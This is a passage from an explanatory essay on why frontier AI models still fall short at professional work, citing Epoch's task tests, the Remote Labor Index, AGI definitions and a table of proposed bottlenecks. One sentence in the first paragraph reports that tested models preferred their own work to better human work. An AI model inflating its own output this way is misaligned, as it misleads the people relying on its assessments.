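The same generation of models still falls short at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

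Epoch's October test used 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgment. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart with far too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

One explanation is that mathematicians can check a proof. Suppose a model has only a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, but a reliable checker throws out every wrong answer. Over 500 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

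1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

A model that almost always fails can still prove a theorem, because proofs can be checked automatically and only one attempt has to succeed. Its attempts aren't really independent, though, since it may lack the necessary idea every time. Most office work depends on the model's typical attempt. For example, nobody has an automatic test for whether a chart is too crowded, so the model has to judge that itself, and one bad decision can spoil the result.

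Unreliability also explains some of the contrast. *Fable Falls On Its Face* describes a question that Fable got wrong only weeks after resolving the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Gemini got the question right, and a GPT model got it right on some trials and wrong on others.

Epoch's results shouldn't count as evidence that models lack common sense as Davis uses the term, since a seven-year-old couldn't design the chart either. The models lacked something closer to professional judgment, which people acquire through years of practice and criticism. The results also come from one small organization whose staff set the tasks and the standard.

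Other evidence supports the same conclusion but also shows rapid progress. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architecture and video editing, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out. Hong and colleagues removed one chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

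Whether such a system counts as AGI again depends on the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He acknowledges that this definition excludes physical work and dealing with other people, and therefore most jobs.

### What each bottleneck would have developers build

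Lenat's solution was to write down more facts, but few researchers now think a lack of facts is the bottleneck. The other main explanations of the bottleneck imply quite different designs.

| Proposed bottleneck | What to build | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | A memory that keeps changing the model after release | Good notes might do the same job |
| Metacognition | Training that rewards a model for knowing when to check, ask or stop | Checking an answer may take the judgment that was missing in the first place |
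| Physical understanding | LeCun's predictors, which learn from video and plan by imagining results | Many mental tasks need little physical skill |
| Using known facts | Training on paired questions where a constraint does and doesn't apply | Ordinary training is already closing the gap |
| Social skill | Training with partners who have private goals and information | Models show the same weakness on questions that involve no people |
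| Research ability | AI researchers with enough computing power to run experiments | Some missing abilities take real-world time to develop |

Mason's compassionate agent doesn't fit in this table because its feelings affect what it tries to do more than what it can do. A developer could add concern for people to any of these designs.

Continual learning means learning new things after training and keeping them. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after release. A new employee who learns on Monday how her boss likes reports will still know on Friday, but a model can apply that preference only if the instructions are in its input again. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a form of amnesia.

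Developers work around this weakness by giving models very long context windows, which hold the text a model can use at one time, or by letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they hide the weakness without removing it. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and won't work for jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest adding a module that continually adjusts the model's parameters, such as a small set of extra parameters. Such a module would have to avoid damaging what the model learned earlier, a common problem when neural networks are trained on new material.

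Burnell and colleagues are more willing to accept a workaround, because they want to measure what a system can do, however it does it, and to test the whole system with its built-in tools. A model that kept excellent notes and always consulted them might therefore pass DeepMind's memory tests without having the kind of memory Hendrycks and colleagues are looking for. Part of the disagreement over whether memory is a bottleneck is about whether notes count as memory.

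Notes work well for facts, such as a client's address, but less well for skills. Epoch's designer probably couldn't write down everything that makes her charts clear, much as the experts of the 1980s couldn't put all their knowledge into rules. The lack of continual learning is therefore a more convincing bottleneck for judgment than for remembering what happened last week.

The proposals also lead to different predictions about the cluttered chart. If the problem is a lack of continual learning, a model that could learn from an editor's corrections on 20 charts should do much better on the next one, and still do better a month later. If the problem is a lack of metacognition, the model should improve without any corrections once it learns to compare its draft with the examples and notice that the draft is too crowded. Epoch could run both tests on the tasks it already has.
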